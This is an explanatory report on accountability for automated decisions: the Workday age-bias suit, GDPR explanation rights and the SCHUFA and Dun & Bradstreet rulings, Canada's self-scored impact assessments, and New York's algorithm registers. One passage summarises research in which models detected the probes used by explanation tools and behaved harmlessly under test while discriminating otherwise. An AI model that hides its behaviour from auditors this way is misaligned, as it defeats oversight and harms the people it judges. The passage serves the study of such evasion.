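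On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Tanya L. Goldman, a former EEOC and Labor Department official who wants stronger regulation, told a congressional committee that the EEOC then dismissed every complaint based on the theory (*Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, 2026). Mills reports that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

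The administration's supporters argue that disparate-impact law pushes employers to favour some groups to make their figures look balanced. Burrows replies that the law protects every group equally and forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer may keep a job-related test unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. The plaintiffs suing Workday could therefore prove a disparity and still lose.

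An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Judge Lin certified the age collective 23 days after Trump signed the order. But the change removes an investigator with its own legal powers and leaves cases to applicants who can find a law firm willing to take them. It may also make employers slightly less afraid to publish a low impact ratio in New York, since the EEOC is now unlikely to act on one, though private lawyers can still use it.

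The Workday case shows how demanding these suits are. The court dismissed the first version of the complaint, and the plaintiffs have amended it several times since. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page, Judge Lin said in January 2026 that there was evidence their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", and questioned whether they could handle a class action. In June the plaintiffs kept their claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. But they lost a race claim they had added without permission (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

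In July 2026 Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. A higher court could still overturn that ruling and undo years of work on the age claims. The March 2027 hearing will take place four years after Mobley sued, and the oldest applications in the age collective will by then be more than six years old. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

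## The European right to an explanation of automated decisions

In the European Union, the GDPR lets people rejected by software ask the company directly how it works. In the United States, Derek Mobley had to sue Workday before he could find out how its matching feature worked. Colorado has since adopted its own duty to explain adverse decisions.

An explanation covers one person's case, so it can reveal errors that don't show up in a bias audit's averages, such as a paid bill recorded as unpaid. But the company writes the explanation, and the person who receives it usually has nothing to check it against.

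### What the regulation says

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes the parts of the GDPR that matter here:

| Provision | What it gives people |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | Notice that a company makes automated decisions, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Article 15 | The same information on request, and a copy of their personal data |
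| Article 22 | A right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions |
| Recital 71 | A statement that people should be able to "obtain an explanation of the decision" |

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. These safeguards do not include an explanation, which is mentioned only in Recital 71. Recitals are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties of their own.

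### The dispute over whether the right existed

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted to put one in the binding text, but the final version included it only in the recital. They also distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it reached one result. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company obtains someone's data, usually before it has decided anything, so they can only require a general account. Article 15 uses the same words, so Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. On that reading, a lender could tell a rejected applicant that it considers income and payment history without explaining why it rejected them.

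Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also thought the distinction between the system and the decision didn't hold for most software. A model usually gives the same output for the same input, so someone who understands the model and knows the input can work out why it produced the result.

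Wachter and her co-authors had a strong point about the drafting history, but the CJEU's 2025 ruling was much closer to Selbst and Powles's view. The court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. It relied partly on Recital 71 and partly on the argument that nobody can contest a decision they don't understand. The GDPR still guarantees this information only for decisions that count as solely automated under Article 22, a limit that Wachter and her co-authors had also stressed.

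### Why compliance is hard to check

That condition gives companies a way to avoid the rule. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every rejection the software recommends, the company can say that a person made each decision. As with New York's hiring law, checking that claim requires the company's own logs and evidence of what its staff did.

The phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" is also vague. In the SCHUFA case, an Advocate General, an independent adviser to the EU court, suggested that companies should generally disclose the factors they use and their weight "on an aggregate level". A lender could follow that advice by saying that address history counts for 20% of its scores, without telling an applicant whether her own address history helped or hurt her.

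Trade secrets are the third obstacle. Scoring companies argue that if they disclosed a formula to customers, competitors could copy it and applicants could learn to manipulate their scores. Both concerns are reasonable, but until 2025 a company could use them to justify telling a rejected applicant almost nothing. Austrian law went further and generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a trade secret.

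### Explanations that are plausible but wrong

A company can also give an explanation that is clear, specific and untrue. This may be an honest mistake. Some models are too complex to describe directly, so companies use a second program to estimate which inputs mattered, and the estimate can be wrong. The customer service department may also be working from a description of an earlier version of the model.

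Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a company could also produce misleading explanations on purpose. They tested LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation programs that feed a model artificial variations of a case and measure how its output changes. The researchers built models that discriminated by race in decisions about real people but detected many of the artificial cases and used a harmless factor for those. The explanation programs often reported the harmless factor.

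In 2020, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared a remote service that gives false explanations for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for one reason and tells them another. They showed that a person who receives a single explanation from such a service cannot rule out that it is false. Contradictions between several explanations could expose a lie, but they found that an observer had a low chance of spotting one in practical settings. They did not show that lenders or employers lie in this way.

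To expose a false explanation, an investigator would need the exact inputs, the score and the software version that produced it. They could then change the input that supposedly mattered and rerun the software. They could also check whether the explanation correctly predicts other people's results. An applicant normally has none of this evidence.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first to test these provisions in court. They worked in Britain and Portugal but sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Some had lost access to the app after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud. Others wanted to know how the companies set fares and allocated trips.

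Uber said its staff had reviewed the fraud cases. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic, so the dismissals counted as solely automated. The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which held the records, and a nominal reviewer is much less useful to a company that must prove what the reviewer did.

The court also rejected the companies' claims that trade secrets justified their refusals. Ola had to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud probability scores. But in October 2023 another Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties.

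### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

The next ruling dealt with decisions split between two companies. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how the scoring worked, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

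The EU court disagreed on 7 December 2023. It ruled that an agency's score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to Richard de la Tour's summary in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024). Otherwise, only the lender would have had a duty to explain, and it did not know the agency's formula.

Unlike Local Law 144, the SCHUFA ruling puts the duty on the company that can fulfil it. But whether the duty applies still depends on how much weight a customer gives the score, which outsiders can't see. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive. If that is true, many of those scores fall outside Article 22. A rejected applicant can't check SCHUFA's claim, and each lender has a reason to agree with it.

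The "draws strongly" test is still harder to avoid than a rule that covers only sole reliance. Recruiters at the Manhattan firm described earlier sort applicants by a vendor's score and never open applications that score below 60. In Europe the firm would probably be drawing strongly on the score, even if its written guidance called it one factor among several.

### A refused phone contract

In the Austrian case, a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, based on Dun & Bradstreet's assessment of her credit. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her showed a very good credit rating. Dun & Bradstreet also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but this did not explain why she had been refused despite that rating.

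The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The company challenged the order, but in October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and that judgment became final. When CK tried to enforce it, the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the judgment. She then sued the city.

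The Vienna court hearing that case had to say exactly what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert. According to the expert, CK needed the following information as a minimum:

1. the personal data that went into her score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
2. the mathematical formula;
3. the value that the company gave her for each factor; and
4. the ranges within which different data earn the same value.

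This would let CK reconstruct her score, but not check that the company had used the formula. Richard de la Tour reports that the expert wanted at least 25 comparable profiles to check this, all from the same period, produced by the same rule and not anonymised. The Vienna court recognised that disclosing these profiles would expose other people's data. It asked the EU court what a "meaningful" explanation had to contain and whether CK was entitled to enough information to verify it.

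### What the court required

The CJEU was fairly clear about what the explanation must contain. The word "meaningful" has slightly different senses in the EU's languages, including useful, relevant and easy to understand, and the court held that the explanation must satisfy all of them. However complicated its system is, the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

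Neither the formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or easy to understand. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers who study explanations call a counterfactual. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the good rating it had disclosed and the bad one behind the refusal. If it had never given CK the profile that the operator used, she could demand that too, because a score about a person is personal data.

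The judges required the explanation to be true but did not say that the applicant must receive enough evidence to confirm it. Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General in the case, had proposed that the applicant should be able to confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judges adopted much of his reasoning but did not repeat this test.

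That may have been sensible. An explanation short enough for most people to understand rarely contains enough detail to test, and a complete formula with 25 other customers' profiles is long and reveals those customers' information. But as a result, somebody other than the applicant has to do the testing.

### An explanation that passes and two that fail

Suppose a credit agency starts everyone at 50 points. It adds 2 points for each year at the current address, up to 20, and subtracts 20 for each unpaid bill. It adds 15 for living in a postcode where few people default. A phone company refuses anyone who scores below 50.

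An applicant has lived at her address for three years, has one unpaid bill on record and lives in a postcode with many defaults. Her score is 50 + 6 − 20 + 0 = 36, and she doesn't get the phone. She asks the agency why, and it writes:

> We based your score on how long you have lived at your address, one unpaid bill from March 2024 and your postcode. You scored 36, and the phone company requires 50. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 56. If you still had the bill but lived in a postcode where few people default, you would have scored 51.

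This explanation would probably pass, because she knows which data affected the decision and what would have changed it. If she paid the bill, she can have the record corrected. She can also object that the agency is judging her by her neighbours.

A letter saying that the agency "weighs socio-demographic and payment data equally using recognised statistical methods" would fail, because she could not tell from it what had led to her refusal. So would a letter containing only this:

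S = 50 + 2 × min(*a*, 10) − 20*b* + 15*c*

The formula is complete and accurate, and an expert could work with it, but most applicants could not, especially if the agency did not say what *a*, *b* and *c* stood for.

Suppose the agency sends the first letter without mentioning the postcode. The letter is still clear, and its arithmetic is correct (50 + 6 − 20 = 36). She can't detect the omission from her own file, because her postcode added nothing to her score. But another applicant with three years at his address and one unpaid bill, in a postcode with few defaults, scored 51 and got a contract, when by the letter's explanation he should also have scored 36.

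This is why the Austrian expert wanted comparison cases. If a hidden factor changes the scores of 10% of customers, a random sample of 25 will include at least one of them about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). If it changes only 2% of scores, the chance falls to about 40%. The sample has to be random because an agency that chose the 25 cases itself could leave out those that would reveal the factor. An investigator with access to the software can more simply change each item in the applicant's file in turn and see which ones affect the score.

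### Who examines a trade secret

The CJEU also ruled that a company can no longer refuse disclosure simply by declaring its formula secret. It must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides whether she may see all or only part of it. Because this decision must be made case by case, Austria could not keep its general exclusion for trade secrets.

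Data protection authorities are well placed to do this. They can already demand any information they need from a company, and their staff have a legal duty of confidentiality, so they can look at other customers' files without showing them to the applicant.

The Vienna court noted that the applicant may be unable to challenge the decision properly if only the authority sees the details. The consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) likewise notes that consumers still have no direct right to the protected logic, though it calls the ruling a first step.

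A more serious gap is that this procedure starts only when a company claims secrecy. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation of their process and data, which may let them avoid disclosing the algorithm. The advice is sound, and simple explanations help applicants, but a company whose explanation is wrong also avoids the only procedure in which an official would necessarily receive the formula. In the postcode example, the agency would not claim secrecy and the applicant would have no reason to complain.

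Even when an official receives the formula, the judgment requires them to weigh the competing interests. It doesn't expressly require them to check whether the explanation matches the system, although the Vienna court had asked about that. An authority could use its existing powers to check, for example by testing a random sample of a company's explanations each year.

### Enforcement and the scoring companies

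Authorities have fined companies for failing to explain decisions properly, which is easier to prove than giving a false explanation. In autumn 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. The company had not given them adequate reasons when they asked. The commissioner needed only the customers' requests and the company's replies to establish this.

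SCHUFA responded to the pressure by presenting a redesigned score in 2025, based on twelve criteria, each worth a set number of points that consumers can add up themselves. The formula is simple enough to publish, which avoids much of the conflict between an explanation that people can understand and one they can verify. A simpler score may predict defaults slightly less well, and publishing the points makes it easier for people to change their behaviour to raise their scores. Applicants still need to find out whether a lender used this score, what else the lender considered and where it set the cut-off.

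### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. One part has already delayed duties under the EU AI Act. Another would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

The Commission wanted the law to state that companies may make solely automated decisions if they meet certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to make the contract exception easier to rely on. A company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, according to the Commission's reasoning in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft for the member states' negotiations.

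The change would mean that more people receive decisions from software alone. It could also lead to more explanations, because companies would have less need for a token human reviewer to make those decisions lawful, and a company that openly automates a decision has to explain it. But companies that wanted to avoid explaining their decisions would still have a reason to keep the reviewer.

The member states have been cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. According to Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), however, the Council's draft had rewritten the article by May, though it kept the familiar "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. The draft moved the point about contracts into a recital and asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates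 the national authorities, to write guidelines on the criteria for Article 22 decisions based on profiling.

Barczentewicz, who supports the Commission's reforms, thinks this gives too much power to the board, which in his view already reads the GDPR too broadly. He is right that courts generally won't review the board's guidelines. Still, published criteria for when a company "draws strongly" on a score, or when human review is genuine, would give inspectors something definite to check.

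People use Article 15, the right of access, to request explanations. A less noticed Commission proposal would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Uber had accused its drivers of such abuse, but the Amsterdam courts rejected the argument. Under the proposal, drivers who want an explanation to challenge a dismissal could face the same argument again. The Council of the EU's February draft would protect them better because it requires the company to demonstrate abusive intent.

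The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In the European Parliament, a joint draft from two committees in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and final negotiations cannot start before then, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 stays as it has been since 2018 until the two sides agree on a text.

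## Impact assessments that score themselves

An algorithmic impact assessment takes place while there is still time to change or drop a system, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation helps people after a company has made a decision about them. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal department that wants a system fills in the assessment questionnaire itself, so its answers determine how many safeguards it has to provide.

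The scoring rules and the final results are public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. They have much more trouble checking the answers.

### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to "administrative decisions", meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a ruling on a permit or benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any system that makes or supports such a decision at any point in the process. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by saying that a score was only one factor among several, the way a New York employer can.

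The directive's scope was less clear at first. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* explains that the directive originally covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision, which led some people to conclude that it excluded systems with a smaller role. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that oversees the directive, wrote the report for a consultation. They say that even software that reads text in a client's documents should be covered. At the time, the directive also left out decisions about the government's own staff, including hiring.

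The exemption for older systems is a larger gap. The 2023 text, reproduced in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, applies only to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risks in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. That deadline may not end the exemption, because the 2023 amendments also set one for "existing systems" that covered only certain new duties.

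### From 106 answers to an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, describes the current scoring. Risk questions add points for features that could make a system harmful, and mitigation questions add points for precautions, such as checking that the data is representative.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
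|---|---|---|
| Risk: project | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: impact | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: data | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: other safeguards | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The online tool turns the answers into a level in four steps:

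1. It adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score, out of 169.
2. It adds up the mitigation points, out of 77.
3. If the department has at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 62 points gets the whole deduction and a department with 61 gets nothing.
4. It converts the result to a percentage. Level I ("little to no impact") runs up to 25%, level II from 26% to 50%, level III from 51% to 75%, and level IV ("very high impact") from 76%.

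A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For mitigation questions this is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions, a department that never found out whether its system has a problem gets a lower risk score than one that looked for the problem and reported it.

The weights also limit how far harm to people can raise the level. A system with the maximum score on all 20 impact questions and on the type of decision would have 60 points, or 36%, which is level II. It would need another 27 points from the other parts to reach level III. Such a system would probably get those points, but the questions about data can still contribute more than all the questions about effects on rights, health and income.

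### How one point can remove the human decision-maker

Suppose a department wants software to rule on applications for a benefit. The department's answers to the assessment give the system 91 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at level III. They also give it 61 mitigation points, one too few for a deduction. Before publishing, the team reviews its answers and decides that its plans for handling appeals deserve one more point. The tool now deducts 15% of the 91 risk points, leaving 77.35, or 46%. The system drops to level II, although the software and its effects on applicants have not changed.

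Under the 2023 text of the directive from the Government of Canada, the change would have these results:

| Duty | Level III | Level II |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A person must make it | The software may make it alone |
| Approval to operate | From the deputy head, the department's most senior official | No special approval |
| Staff training | Documentation and courses | Documentation only |
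| Information for the public | A notice and a published description of the system | A notice only |
| Plans in case the system fails | Required | Not required |
| Expert review | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Explanation when refusing a benefit | Required | Required |

The deduction has a reasonable purpose, since a system with good safeguards should do less harm. But it lets a department drop the human decision-maker in exchange for things like an audit trail and a privacy plan. The tool also gives credit for some precautions that the directive already requires at every level, such as a way to challenge the decision. Consultation counts for little, since a department that scores nothing for it can still collect the other 67 points, which is 87% of the maximum, and get the deduction.

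The same thing can happen at the other boundaries. A system with a raw score between 76% and 88% can drop from level IV to level III, where it no longer needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. A system scoring between 26% and 29% can drop from level II to level I, which requires neither expert review nor public notice.

*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early paper on the tool, says the scores are transparent so that users can see where they "accrue risk" and how to reduce it. Departments could use an older version of the tool as many times as they needed, and their answers stayed on their own computers. This helps a conscientious team learn which safeguards to add, but it would also help a team looking for the easiest way to score below a threshold. Outsiders could not tell the two teams apart, because departments have to publish only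 the final results.

Many systems never come near the higher levels. One assessment in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system that helps manage the employment insurance claims workload. Its 29 mitigation points are too few to earn a deduction from its 30 risk points, but it is at level I anyway. Officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about their file. The directive doesn't require the department to post a notice that it uses the system, so a client may have no particular reason to ask.

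### Missing and late assessments

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed an early newspaper report that there had been only one assessment, which the Treasury Board had submitted itself. National Defence had reportedly skipped an assessment. Departments had published five by the third review of the directive, in 2022–23, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 by August 2024, from bodies including the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

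These counts don't give a compliance rate, because nobody has published the number of systems that should have had an assessment. Bitar and colleagues cite a government briefing that found more than 300 AI projects at various stages in 2019–20. Many of those probably made no decisions about people, began before the cut-off date, or never went into use. The report suggests several reasons for the low count, including the cut-off, the pandemic, and institutions that had not heard of the directive.

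A missing assessment on the government's website does not show whether a department is breaking the directive. The department may not have heard of the directive, or it may have only old systems, in which case it is not breaking it. Wright and colleagues called this situation null compliance in New York. Canada's separate AI Register, the subject of *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), may eventually help outsiders notice which assessments are missing.

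Some departments published their assessments only after the system was in use. The original directive required publication but set no deadline, so these departments had not clearly broken it. The directive also required an outside expert to review systems at level II and above, but it did not specify whether the review had to come before launch, and departments could keep it private. Clients therefore had only the department's own description of its system.

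The government can punish breaches with measures ranging from extra training to financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's powers. When Bitar and colleagues wrote, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive, so a department that ignored it had little to fear. The same Secretariat office maintains the questionnaire, helps departments fill it in and oversees their compliance. It has good reasons to prefer persuasion, since departments that fear punishment may stop asking it for help.

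### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even if an organisation answers every question accurately, the choice of questions is still open to dispute. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that the people who design and carry out an assessment help define impacts rather than simply discovering them, because they decide which effects to count and how to measure them. Those decisions also determine what anyone can later hold the organisation to account for.

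In Canada, the Secretariat chose the questions and their weights after consulting public institutions, academics and civil society groups. A department can't drop an inconvenient category the way a company writing its own assessment could. But the Secretariat and the department answering the questions are both part of the government that wants to use the software.

Even a sensible measure can miss the harm it is meant to track. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that keeps the gap in its face recognition model's accuracy between young Black women and older white men below 10%. The target doesn't measure the distress of people whom the software repeatedly fails to recognise, or the money they lose as a result.

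The Canadian questionnaire has a similar weakness. It takes into account whether a decision is reversible. If a department wrongly stops a benefit and restores it six months later, it has reversed the decision, but the claimant may have lost her home by then. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) breaks the assessment process into ten components and describes how each can fail. It treats "harms and redress" separately from impacts for this sort of reason. A department can score the impact correctly without owing the claimant any compensation.

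### Do assessments help if nobody checks them?

Supporters argue that assessments improve systems even when no outsider verifies the answers. A team that has to think about appeals and biased data at the design stage can still change its plans easily, but by the time an inspector finds the same problems after launch, the system is finished and a contract may have been signed. The written answers also give later investigators a record of what the team knew and why it made its choices. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* defends assessments as a step from principles to practice, drawing on the institute's work testing them with England's health service.

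This is plausible, and Canada's procedure suits it, because departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. But there is little evidence that assessments change systems.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) tested three assessment forms, including Canada's, by having university students play roles such as product manager and assess an imaginary AI system. It found some signs that the exercise changed how the students saw the system's risks, but they didn't have to fix a real system or meet a deadline. Participants in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) expected to use the template they were helping to create to guide design as well as for compliance, but this was a prediction about their own behaviour.

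*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* describes 107 assessments that Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out with people building recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at a large online company. A company can evidently run many assessments. But the study examines what practitioners found difficult and what they needed, and a company can meet those needs without making its products any fairer.

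A better test would compare assessed systems with similar unassessed ones, or at least record what each team changed. Canada could easily record these changes by requiring departments to publish the design-stage questionnaire alongside the final one. Readers could then see which safeguards a team had added between the two. The team might have added some of them anyway, but if the two versions were nearly always identical, the claim that assessment improves design would look weak.

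There is better evidence that publication helps outsiders. For a report republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer. He uses the assessments to understand software that affects whether his clients can work legally and whether they have to live apart from their spouses. How useful the assessments are depends on how accurate their answers are, so someone has to check them.

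### Revisions to the directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has revised the questionnaire repeatedly. The first version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had about 57 questions. A later version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 85, and the current one has 106. More questions can reveal more risks, but they also produce more answers that may go unchecked. The Secretariat has also written a guide to completing the questionnaire. According to its page on the *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the guide should improve the "consistency and quality" of responses, which suggests that departments had been answering unevenly.

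Changes to the directive itself did more to make it checkable. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the results of the third review. Since April 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment before a system goes into use, along with either the expert's full review or a plain-language summary. They must also test the underlying model for bias, whereas the directive previously mentioned only the data. A citizen who knows a system is in use can now establish a breach by finding no assessment on the government's website, unless the system is an older one that is exempt.

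The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and, before launch, send the Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview of these summaries. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, so that an inspector could compare these records with the original answers in the assessment.

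A signature makes one named person responsible, but the department is still vouching for itself, and a department that wrongly thinks its system is exempt would send nothing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also proposed deleting the directive's section on sanctions, because a broader government policy already covers them. The government seems to have adopted at least part of the plan. According to the tool's current page, departments must approve their assessments as well as update them, and the page refers to a second reporting duty with the same number as the proposed one.

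The most direct response to self-scoring is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), which makes checking the questionnaire the reviewer's first task. The reviewer compares the department's answers with its documents and confirms the impact level. If the assessment needs correcting, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the problem. In the benefit example, a reviewer could ask what justified the 62nd mitigation point and whether the system belonged at level II.

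The department still chooses the reviewer and may pay them, as an employer in New York does with its auditor. The guide is more careful about this than New York's rule. It says the department has to assess whether payment creates a conflict of interest, recommends experts from outside the department, and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. But reviewers don't have to reproduce the system's results, and they get access to the model only "where possible". If the department doesn't want to publish the whole review, it writes the summary itself in consultation with the reviewer.

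Level I systems, such as the one for employment insurance, need no review. If a department's mistaken answers put its system at level I, the department therefore avoids the check most likely to find the mistake. The Secretariat could address this at modest cost by sending a random sample of level I assessments to outside experts each year.

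## Public registers of government algorithms

A public register should help readers notice when a government uses a system without publishing an impact assessment for it. But the agencies that use these systems usually supply the entries themselves, and readers can't see what the agencies leave out.

### How a register works

New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) requires every city agency to report each algorithmic tool it used at least once during the year. A tool counts if it relies on machine learning, predictive analytics or similar methods and helps the agency make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, benefits, safety or access to services. The law excludes spreadsheets, calculators and tools for internal matters such as ordering office supplies.

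Each agency applies this definition itself, with help from examples in the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). A statistical model that identifies which clients are likely to complete a programme counts if the agency uses it to give those clients priority, but a similar analysis that managers only read does not. An online form that applies eligibility rules from state law doesn't count either, although a programming error in it could cause people to lose a benefit. The office also excludes a model that predicts which of an agency's vehicles will break down, because it has no material effect on the public, but doesn't say whether the same would apply to ambulances.

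For each tool, the agency describes its purpose and data, explains how staff use the results, and names any vendor "when feasible". The latest edition also includes questions on how often the agency uses the tool and how far the tool acts without a person. No question covers the tool's accuracy or how many people have complained about it.

One of the fuller entries covers a child-protection model at the Administration for Children's Services. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year and can give about 3,000 of them an extra review, so the model picks the cases where a child seems most likely to suffer severe harm. The entry says that investigators and reviewers never see the scores, and it describes the model's inputs only broadly, as the agency's data on past and present involvement with child welfare. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports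 that a tool the agency uses to identify children at risk of violence draws on neighbourhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status. If this is the same model, and retraining has not removed those inputs, a parent would not learn about them from the register.

The law contains no penalty and assigns nobody to look for omissions. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the technology office said that agencies certify their own lists and "we accept that certification" (transcript in citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). He also reported 100% compliance for four years running (citymeetings.nyc, *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, 2024). The office could not independently verify every list, so that figure can only mean that every agency had replied.

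In the report for 2025, 39 of the 58 participating agencies listed no tools. Some probably use none. Others may have decided that their software falls outside the definition, or may not know what a distant office has bought. An agency may also withhold an entry if publishing it would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation, and it doesn't have to disclose that it has done so. The table shows zero for all of these agencies, so readers can't tell these cases apart. Wright and colleagues had the same problem with employers that posted no bias audit.

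### A task force without a list

New York first tried to survey its algorithms through the task force it launched in 2018. The group took almost a year to hold a public meeting, in April 2019, where members confirmed that the city still had not given them a list of its systems, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a privacy group. They never received one, and Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) reports that the task force failed to obtain even basic information about the systems in use and that a city spokesman did not respond when asked why.

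The law that created the task force did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information, which gave them some grounds to withhold it, as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) noted in its final report. Members also disagreed about what to count as an automated decision system. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a non-government member who disputed that a broad definition had been an obstacle. The member argued that even a spreadsheet could qualify, depending on what an agency used it for. This is reasonable, since a spreadsheet that ranks families for housing can do as much harm as specialised software. The city later adopted a narrower definition in Local Law 35.

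Two outside groups acted in April 2019 without waiting for the city. The AI Now Institute, a research group, published its own list of systems that the city used, and MuckRock, a news site that files public records requests, asked for any available records about them.

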